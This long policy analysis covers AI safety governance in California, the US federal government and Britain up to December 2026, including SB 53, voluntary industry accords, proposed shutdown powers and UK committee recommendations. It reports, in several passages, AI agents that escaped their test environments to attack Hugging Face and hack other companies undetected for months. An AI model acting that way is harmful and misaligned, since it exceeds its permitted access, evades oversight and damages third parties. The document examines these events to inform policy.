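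It's also uncertain how much protection the lost provisions would have given. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed after the attack on Hugging Face, says that some AI agents had worked undetected for months to hack other companies. Being able to shut down a model is of little use until someone notices that it has gone wrong. Auditors might have found weaknesses in the test environments beforehand, but only if they had examined companies' internal testing as well as their preparations for release.

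Senate support did not grow after the expert report. SB 53 received three fewer votes in favor and seven more against than SB 1047 had in May 2024, although the earlier vote was on an unfinished version. But the governor signed SB 53, whereas he had vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it.

It may also have influenced other states. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, says that California inspired them. But Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, before SB 53 passed, that both states were already considering bills on safety plans and annual audits. California's example probably made those laws easier to pass but was not their only source.

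### Whether the report made the law possible or replaced a stronger one

There is good evidence that the report shaped SB 53. An official analysis for the California Assembly says that the bill "seeks to implement the report’s recommendations", and *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also says that the bill adopts key elements of the report. The report may also have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill, because he had said he wanted a scientific basis for regulation and could point to one from experts he had chosen.

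A critic could reply that the Legislature had already passed a bill and that the report helped Newsom replace it with a weaker one. The same Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom announced the group on the day of the veto, which gave him a better answer to his critics than a veto alone, and he chose an opponent of the bill as one of its leaders.

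His reasons for the veto also fit SB 53 badly. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 also concentrates on developers that use enormous amounts of computing power. If he had mainly needed evidence about which models were dangerous, the new law would probably draw the line somewhere else. Bommasani and colleagues partly defended such thresholds, calling them imperfect but necessary. Newsom could also say that wrongly requiring a company to publish a document does less harm than wrongly requiring it to undergo audits. But in that case, he signed SB 53 largely because it demanded less, which he could have known without nine months of research.

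The report does not seem responsible for everything SB 53 lacked. The working group supported independent evaluation, and Wiener's bill still included annual audits after the report came out. Legislators removed them between July and September, while changing the bill to satisfy its opponents. The group is easier to blame for the missing shutdown requirement because it deliberately avoided the subject, though legislators could still have added one.

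Records of the negotiations could help settle the question. If Newsom's staff had told Wiener in 2024 that the governor would sign a bill limited to disclosure, the report contributed little beyond a respectable justification for signing one. If they had rejected such a bill, the report more likely changed his mind. Drafts and messages from August 2025 might show who asked to remove the audits, and whether they cited the experts or the cost. Without these records, the most plausible account is that the report influenced SB 53's content and made the bill safer to sign, after the veto had already ruled out a stronger law.

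### The first year of SB 53

Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" but say that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They wrote their review mainly to guide officials who must implement such laws, and it does not measure whether SB 53 has made companies more careful.

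They were also partly reviewing their own idea. Cuéllar, one of the authors, had co-led the working group and now works for Anthropic, which the law regulates. Singer was a lead writer of both reports. Another author, Michael Chen, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. Their praise for the law's approach is therefore weak evidence that it works, but their criticism is more convincing because they had little reason to exaggerate the law's faults.

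The attack on Hugging Face exposed one of those faults. SB 53 sets a high bar for the incidents companies must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It covers events involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or damage. An attack on another company by hundreds of AI agents might not clearly meet this definition. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses, which are often the best warning of a later disaster.

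The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This could be one of its most useful provisions, because OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own test environments when they attacked. But the bill exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law. This keeps sensitive details from hackers, but the public also can't find out whether OpenAI had warned officials about anything similar.

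Newsom's approach in 2025 was reasonable in that SB 53 was meant to generate evidence for later laws. But he seems to have changed his mind in 2026 mostly because of warnings from people inside AI companies and revelations about the attacks. Meanwhile, the US AI Safety Institute, which he had cited in his veto message as a promising source of guidance, had changed its name twice and stopped publishing its assessments.

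### Two laws for auditors that companies need not hire

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent evaluation. SB 813 creates a system for certifying "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess the safety of AI models. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that it put one of the working group's main recommendations into law. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and openness.

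Both laws regulate these bodies, but neither requires developers to use them, so independent verifiers might find no customers. Newsom ordered officials to publish the requirements for verifiers applying for certification by 1 May 2027, almost two years after the working group recommended more outside evaluation, and to start implementing the auditor law by 1 December 2027.

There is a practical case for passing these laws first. If legislators had required every large developer to be audited before there were enough competent auditors, companies might have hired poor ones. But the same laws could have required audits from a later date, which would have given auditors a reason to prepare.

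### Advice in 59 days

Newsom signed his executive order on 18 September 2026. He told the state's Government Operations Agency to work with national experts and report by 16 November on at least four possible changes to the law:

1. Verifiers would work inside developers' laboratories and carry out regular audits.
2. They would check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already have to produce.
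3. Developers would have to build a "kill switch", which verifiers would keep testing.
4. Companies would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lost control of AI systems.

In 2024 he had asked the experts for a general approach to AI, but this time he asked whether particular safeguards were feasible and likely to work. The narrower task probably helped the agency finish in 59 days, compared with 261 for the working group. The agency could also build on the earlier report. One of its four outside experts, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, had reviewed that report in draft.

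Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. According to his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set safety standards for AI companies, and the companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. Contractors, who were dropped from SB 53 in 2025, would gain whistleblower protection.

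The agency also addressed the risk that auditors would be too friendly to the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. In suggestions that would go well beyond SB 813, the agency said that officials might assign auditors to companies and that the state should be able to revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent enough.

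The strongest proposal is a power to order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to issue the order. It would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order once the danger had passed and investigate what had happened. These rules would address some of the objections to the federal government's treatment of Anthropic in June, which followed no published standard.

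The agency went beyond Newsom's four questions by proposing limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That information would help officials decide when limits were necessary, and could be useful even if legislators rejected the limits.

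The table separates the laws California has passed from the measures it is still considering.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Grade of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Duty to disclose |
| SB 813 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary commitment, if a developer uses a verifier |
| AB 1405 | Signed; implementation due to begin by December 2027 | None; the duties fall on auditors |
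| State standards and independent testing | Proposed | Duty to test or contain |
| Incident reports within 48 hours | Proposed | Duty to disclose |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Proposed | Government power to stop |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Proposed | Government power to stop |

The attacks seem to have moved Newsom further than the 2025 report did, which fits Tama's finding that commissions have more influence after a crisis. Newsom also faced less political risk because he is about to leave office, and another governor will have to sign or veto any strict rules he recommends. CalMatters describes him as a likely presidential candidate, and federal inaction gave him a chance to contrast California with Washington.

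The proposals need new legislation. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, but Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in Congress. A law passed in the regular 2027 session would usually take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators could bring it into force immediately with a two-thirds vote. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". That promise does not cover independent testing, which both groups of experts supported and which California still leaves to the companies' discretion.

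## The US federal government: reviews alongside voluntary commitments

Federal bodies have been reviewing AI since 2018, and presidents and Congress have acted on much of their advice. But by December 2026 no federal law required the developers of frontier AI to publish a safety plan, test their models or hire an auditor. The government relied mainly on voluntary commitments from the companies while it ordered further study.

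### A commission on staying ahead

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in a 2018 defence law. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In March 2021 they published a final report of more than 700 pages, warning that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI. Most of their proposals were about funding, chips, research and staff.

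The table follows eight of those proposals. Some would build up American capability, while others were meant to make AI safer or more accountable.

| Proposal | Aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Raise civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Capability | Spending stayed far below this |
| Subsidise American chip factories | Capability | Congress did so in 2022 |
| Work with Japan and the Netherlands to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China | Capability | Both countries introduced controls in 2023 |
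| Give researchers shared computing power and data | Capability | A pilot began in January 2024 |
| Found a government academy for technologists | Capability | Not adopted |
| Have NIST develop standards and tools for judging whether AI is reliable | Safety | NIST published a voluntary framework in 2023 |
| Declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons | Safety | The Biden administration adopted this policy in 2022 |
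| Make security agencies assess risks to civil liberties before using AI | Safety | In October 2024 the White House required security agencies, including intelligence agencies, to assess the risks of high-impact uses of AI |

These examples don't establish an overall adoption rate. Among them, the safety proposals fared no worse than the others, but they were also much less demanding. They dealt with the government's own conduct or with voluntary standards, and none required a private company to do anything. That is understandable, since Congress had asked the commissioners about national security and they reported 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

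The commission doesn't deserve all the credit for the measures on chips either. Members of Congress had introduced a bill in 2020 to subsidise factories, and a worldwide chip shortage helped persuade their colleagues.

### What outlasted the 2023 order

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 required many more reviews. Within 90 days, nine agencies, including the Defense and Treasury departments, had assessed the risks that AI posed to critical infrastructure and sent their assessments to the Department of Homeland Security, according to SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals*. Other studies took longer. The Commerce Department considered whether to restrict models whose weights anyone can download, and recommended monitoring them instead. Homeland Security studied how AI might help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

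In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than 100 in all, on schedule. This isn't comparable with the share of commissions' recommendations that are carried out, which is rarely as high. The administration was reporting on itself, the actions included hiring drives and guidance as well as reports, and Biden was instructing agencies that already worked for him.

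One part of the order did bind developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to make companies share the results of safety tests on their most powerful models with the Commerce Department. They also had to report any computing clusters large enough to train such models. John Allison of the security company Checkmarx told SC Media he wanted to know what the government would do with the information. Commerce proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

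Most of the written work survived. NIST's guidance on generative AI is still in use, and so is the pilot, launched under Biden's order, that gives researchers computing power. The government's AI testing centre kept working under new names. The developers' duty to report did not survive, because it rested on an executive order that the next president could revoke. It also needed an administration that wanted to enforce it, whereas findings are useful to a new administration whoever commissioned them.

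PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) argues that the June 2026 order, which invites developers to submit models for testing before release, follows the same logic as Biden's. Both presidents wanted officials to know about powerful models before the public got them. Trump's version is voluntary, but developers who take part submit the model itself rather than their own test results, so testers could learn more.

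### Two rounds of promises

Biden had also asked companies to make voluntary safety commitments, and in July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented these as a step towards an executive order and legislation. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed them but found them vague about accountability, enforcement and timing. The companies had agreed to keep the commitments until regulations covering much the same issues came into force, but more than three years later Congress had not passed any.

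On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a new one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. It describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model during training and use, for example for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
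3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer also covers the kind of accident that happened in July. Each company promised to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

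The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check a company's work. But the 2023 signatories also promised to report publicly on what their systems could and couldn't do, as Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* explains, while the new accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits. Two of the largest companies, Amazon and Microsoft, signed in 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories.

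Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who lead two of the signatories, had recently resisted closer oversight. In May, they called Trump to oppose a voluntary 90-day government review of new models, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). They may have become more worried after the attack on Hugging Face. They may also have found the accord easier to accept because it doesn't involve government testers.

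### A risk study with a sceptic in charge

Trump announced the task force under Jay Clayton five days after the accord. When it first met, on 15 October, its members adopted a charter that established it for 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027. They also divided up the work, as Clayton described in a CNBC interview reported in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*:

- Emil Michael of the Pentagon leads a committee on reporting and response, which is to design a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks.
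- Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director, leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on carrying out the accord.

The task force members have relevant experience, but mostly in finance, law and business. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the audits of public companies, so he should know how auditors can fail. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Martin Casado, who opposed SB 1047, is at the same firm.

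According to Gold, the science advisers' work on cybersecurity will include critical infrastructure, and their work on biosecurity will include research that could be used for good or harm. Their remaining subject, "model control and accountability", could include almost anything about AI agents that escape their developers' control.

Clayton said David Sacks would lead the study. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-chairs the science council and was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026. He lobbied in the spring for a shorter government review of new models and helped add the words that rule out mandatory licensing, according to a source cited by Tech Times. He wrote at about the same time that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

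A reassuring report would warrant some caution, because Sacks had taken a public position on regulation before the study began and the president who receives the report agrees with him. An alarming report would be more persuasive for the same reason. If a committed opponent of regulation signed a finding that companies can't reliably control their agents, Republicans in Congress would struggle to dismiss it as an attempt to justify new rules.

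In four months, the advisers can interview developers and collect existing research, but they probably can't run many experiments of their own. The surgeon general's committee on smoking also relied on existing research, but it had thousands of published articles to read. Much of the evidence about AI agents belongs to the companies, which have agreed to hire auditors but not to share the auditors' findings with the science council.

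### Dates without penalties

On 3 December, task force members met the six companies and agreed on dates for the accord. The deadlines are close together and unusually precise for a voluntary agreement. All five commitments below are voluntary, the weakest grade of safeguard, so the table shows the grade each would have if Congress made it compulsory. The wording comes from the White House statement as reported by CNA (2026) and by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

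| Commitment | Date | Grade if compulsory | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Duty to test or contain | The team's size and authority |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Duty to test or contain | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Duty to disclose | How soon the controls must work |
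| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Duty to test or contain | How strict the standards must be |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | None, unless the board must act on what it finds | Whether the meeting takes place |

A company could meet every deadline without completing an audit. If it hired an auditor on the last day of December, the board committee would meet within a month, probably before the auditor had found out much. The task force's 120 days would end less than two weeks later. Clayton could then report that all six companies had auditors, but he might not yet know whether any auditor had found a serious problem.

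A company that misses a date faces no automatic penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it provides for no fines and names no supervising agency. The government does have some indirect ways to pressure a company.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. Tech Policy Press argued in 2023 that public commitments would help it do so, because the companies would produce records that officials could compare with their claims. Clayton has said that the government would enforce the law against any wrongdoing in AI through the FTC or the Justice Department. Such enforcement could work against a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor. It would be much harder to use against a company that admitted it was late, and harder still over the board meeting, which the companies only promised to aim for.

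The administration could also retaliate in some other way. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force warned in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies have reason to take the warning seriously, because in June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. But officials might hesitate to punish an American developer over a late audit when their main aim is to stay ahead of China.

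Unlike the voluntary federal commitments, some state laws are binding. Several states now require safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois has passed a requirement for safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm also notes that the accord carries an antitrust risk, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and people have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow down.

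### Whether companies should define their own oversight

Administration officials see the voluntary approach as a way to reduce risk without losing the US lead over China. Trump told industry executives that "we have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead", according to The Straits Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed some warnings from AI leaders as alarmist and wanted the industry to regulate itself.

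In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways because it could lead to a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato had criticised the June arrangements as disguised licensing, so its more favourable view of the accord fits its general dislike of requiring government permission. The best practical argument for this approach is that detailed technical rules may soon be obsolete. Mondaq suggests that a general requirement for effective controls and independent tests might outlast a rule about how companies must build a model.

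Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, disagrees. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord leaves AI developers free to decide how much oversight they will have and what it will cover. A company could hire an auditor to check that it follows its internal procedures without asking whether those procedures are adequate. He had argued earlier, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, that the real issue is whether democratic institutions or the people who control AI write its rules. Google and Meta, which both signed the accord, give money to Brookings, but this doesn't seem to have softened his criticism.

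The two sides disagree less about technical standards than they appear to. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (July 2026) supports letting companies help write standards, as long as governments and civil society take part and the standards can be enforced. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, similarly writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective but needs the government's involvement.

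Wheeler has the better argument about oversight. The speed of technological change is a good reason to let engineers decide how to contain an AI agent, but not to let the company choose its own auditor, limit the audit's scope and keep the results to itself. Rules about independence and publication would not become obsolete when a new model came out. Financial auditors have worked under such rules for decades, as Clayton knows from his time at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

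The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A trial period could help Congress write better rules, because legislators could see which audits found real problems. But they would need to read the audits, or at least a reliable summary, and the accord doesn't give them that right.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

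| Proposal | Main sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models cause to outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

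Each proposal would give the government a power to stop, the strongest grade of safeguard, and so would go much further than the accord. The MONITOR Act would turn the informal licensing of June and July into a legal process. The SAFE AI Act is the broadest proposal, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act resemble the reviewers that Zoë Baird wanted Congress to place inside companies while a commission studied the subject. The FRONTIER Act has a clearer link to an earlier review. In June 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House task force on AI, released a long draft law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 18 months after the task force published its 89 recommendations. The table of contents from Trahan's office lists sections on transparency,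 independent audits and whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act grew out of these sections.

The House task force thus seems to have helped at least one of its leaders prepare a bill, but crediting it with the strong powers now under discussion would go too far. The draft would have suspended some state AI laws for three years, while the revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place. Between the two versions, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and public concern about AI grew sharply.

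### Whether the task force displaced a law

Congress was already moving slowly on AI legislation before the White House created the task force, so the dates give little support to any suspicion that the task force was meant to stop Congress from legislating. Obernolte and Trahan had split their draft into 11 bills so that fewer committees would have to consider each one. On 17 September, before either the accord or the task force existed, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that bills from the package had cleared the House Science Committee in July but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". The FRONTIER Act was with another committee and had not yet had a hearing.

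He still hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. The task force could have made that less likely by giving Republican leaders a reason to wait. But the elections gave supporters of strong regulation a reason to wait too, because they could expect a more favourable Congress in January. Schiff and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their proposals in the weeks after the task force began work, so it didn't discourage everyone from writing a stronger bill.

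The accord more likely displaced a proposal within the administration. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials were considering an independent regulator to vet AI models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine those who break them. Two months later the companies agreed to hire their own auditors instead. Officials may have dropped the idea for other reasons, or may still return to it, but an industry regulator with the power to fine would have been a stronger safeguard than the accord.

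The new Congress will have a better chance of passing an AI law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majority at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who favours much stricter regulation, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. If every Democrat supported it, it would need only four Republican votes.

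Trump could still veto the bill. To override him, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted with them, they would have to persuade 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Wiblin doubts they could do this for a strong law without another shocking incident. Trump opposed binding rules before he appointed the task force, so he would probably veto such a bill even without the task force. However, the accord lets him say the companies are already dealing with the problem.

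Congress could act on some matters despite the threat of a veto. Wiblin suggests that measures such as mandatory incident reports or whistleblower protection might win enough Republican votes to override one. Legislators could also fund the government's testing centre through the annual defence bill, which a president finds hard to reject. And they could question company staff under oath to get evidence that the science advisers may not be able to obtain.

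Democrats have not settled who would lead this work. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, left open the possibility of creating a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea because it would take subjects away from them. A new committee could bring together work now split among several committees, as the original Obernolte–Trahan bill would have needed, but it might spend its first months on another review.

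The new Congress meets in January, about six weeks before the task force's 120 days end. If its leaders waited for Sacks's report before holding hearings, that would delay the hearings by those six weeks, which is a short time for a major law. The delay would be much longer if the task force extended its work or recommended more study and legislators agreed to wait again.

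## The United Kingdom and the European Union: expert advice with and without legislation

The European Commission appointed a group of experts on AI in 2018, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023. Both took advice early, but EU law now obliges developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks, while Britain still depends on developers' consent.

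### Britain's missing bill

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, said he would not rush to regulate AI, asking how his government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. A week later, at the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain founded its testing institute, AISI. In February 2024 Sunak's government said that every country would eventually have to legislate once the risks were better understood, but it did not say when, or how much understanding would be enough.

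That May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate and to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing. Labour, which won the election in July, had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, was more tentative, saying the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

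Officials started drafting a bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* says that a draft was due by the end of 2024 and that the government had promised a consultation for late 2025. Neither had appeared by spring 2026. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer and immediately abolished the three-year-old department for science and technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. By December 2026, almost two and a half years after the King's Speech, the government had still not introduced a bill on frontier AI.

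Parliament has dealt with AI mainly in laws about other subjects. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which took 14 months to pass, lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough found in October that they had not used the power. Meakin-Durrant reports in *Westminster 'must get better at governing for a world with AI'* that Darren Jones, then a senior minister, defended giving ministers powers before they had consulted on how to use them, because the Online Safety Act had taken eight years. The power would be a poor basis for making developers contain their agents, since Parliament designed it for online content.

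A second measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was in the House of Lords in the autumn. It would make essential services such as hospitals and power companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government was considering whether to extend the bill to serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an attack. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would then have to report it, but the company that built the agent would not.

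The only bills aimed directly at AI came from individual members. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed an AI regulator in 2023 and again in 2025. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, defined by a system's potential to seriously damage British security. The bill would also let the government restrict systems that might lead to superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, which Sobel's did not have.

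Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain did not need a ban because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence, and because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstated the law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports him explaining that a developer who copies unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the work's owners but is not forbidden to train a model. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not apply to models that companies train in California and sell in Britain.

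### Ten gaps and a proposed regulator

On 13 October a Commons committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as it described in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its first report on 18 November. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party.

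The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The table lists these gaps, the remedies SCL describes, and the grade of safeguard each remedy would provide if Parliament enacted it.

| Gap | Proposed remedy | Grade of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm | Ministers decide what risks society should accept | None until a rule applies the limits |
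| No legal power to get access to models | Developers give independent evaluators meaningful access | Duty to test or contain |
| No independent check of safety claims | A regulator can require one | Duty to test or contain |
| Weak controls on training and internal use | A regulator can pause high-risk training and testing | Government power to stop |
| No required safety evidence before release | Developers submit assessments to outside scrutiny | Duty to test or contain |
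| No compulsory incident reports | Developers report incidents and near misses | Duty to disclose |
| No power to halt a dangerous system | A regulator can delay, ban or suspend it | Government power to stop |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stricter conditions for these models | Duty to test or contain |
| Unclear liability | The law says who in the supply chain is responsible | Outside the four grades |
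| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for staff | Outside the four grades |

The committee wants ministers to put these measures in an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce it. The bill would go further than anything California has enacted and would cover systems that companies use only internally, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers would also have to repeat their safety assessments when a system's abilities or uses changed materially.

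Besides the bill, MPs want a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing AI and an international convention. They don't specify how dangerous a model must be before a regulator could stop it, because they think elected ministers should decide that. This is sensible, but it leaves the most contentious decision to a government that has avoided making it since 2024.

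### What a select committee can and cannot compel

A select committee is a group of MPs who examine the work of a government department. The Commons gives it the power to summon people and demand documents. Anyone who refuses may be in contempt of Parliament, but MPs have almost no way to punish them. The Commons last fined someone in 1666. In 2019 it formally reprimanded Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to give evidence to a committee, and less than four months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser.

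Committees also can't summon people who are abroad. Mark Zuckerberg turned down repeated invitations from a Commons committee in 2018, though the committee obtained internal Facebook documents by ordering an American businessman to hand them over while he was visiting London. A committee investigating AI could demand papers from Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but it could not compel OpenAI's executives in San Francisco to appear.

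The committee can't order a developer to submit a model for testing, or make ministers introduce a bill or find time for one. By convention the government replies to a committee's report within two months, in this case by mid-January 2027, but ministers may reject every recommendation.

### What ministers have said since

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point because recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. He promised to make AI the main subject of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he wants other countries to agree on, including prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers, both of which the committee had proposed as British law.

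Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI but no AI safety bill. He also disclosed that hackers had used AI tools in a recent attack on the welfare department, and ordered an investigation and two reviews in response. His response also included an amendment to the cyber security bill that would commit the government to a further review of whether the bill should cover the government's own services.

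The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more direct in a BBC interview on 6 December, saying that no single country could legislate for technology developed mainly in the United States and China. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he also warned that Britain might lose access to companies' best models if it forced them to allow independent testing. He appears to have rejected one of the committee's central proposals before the government formally replied.

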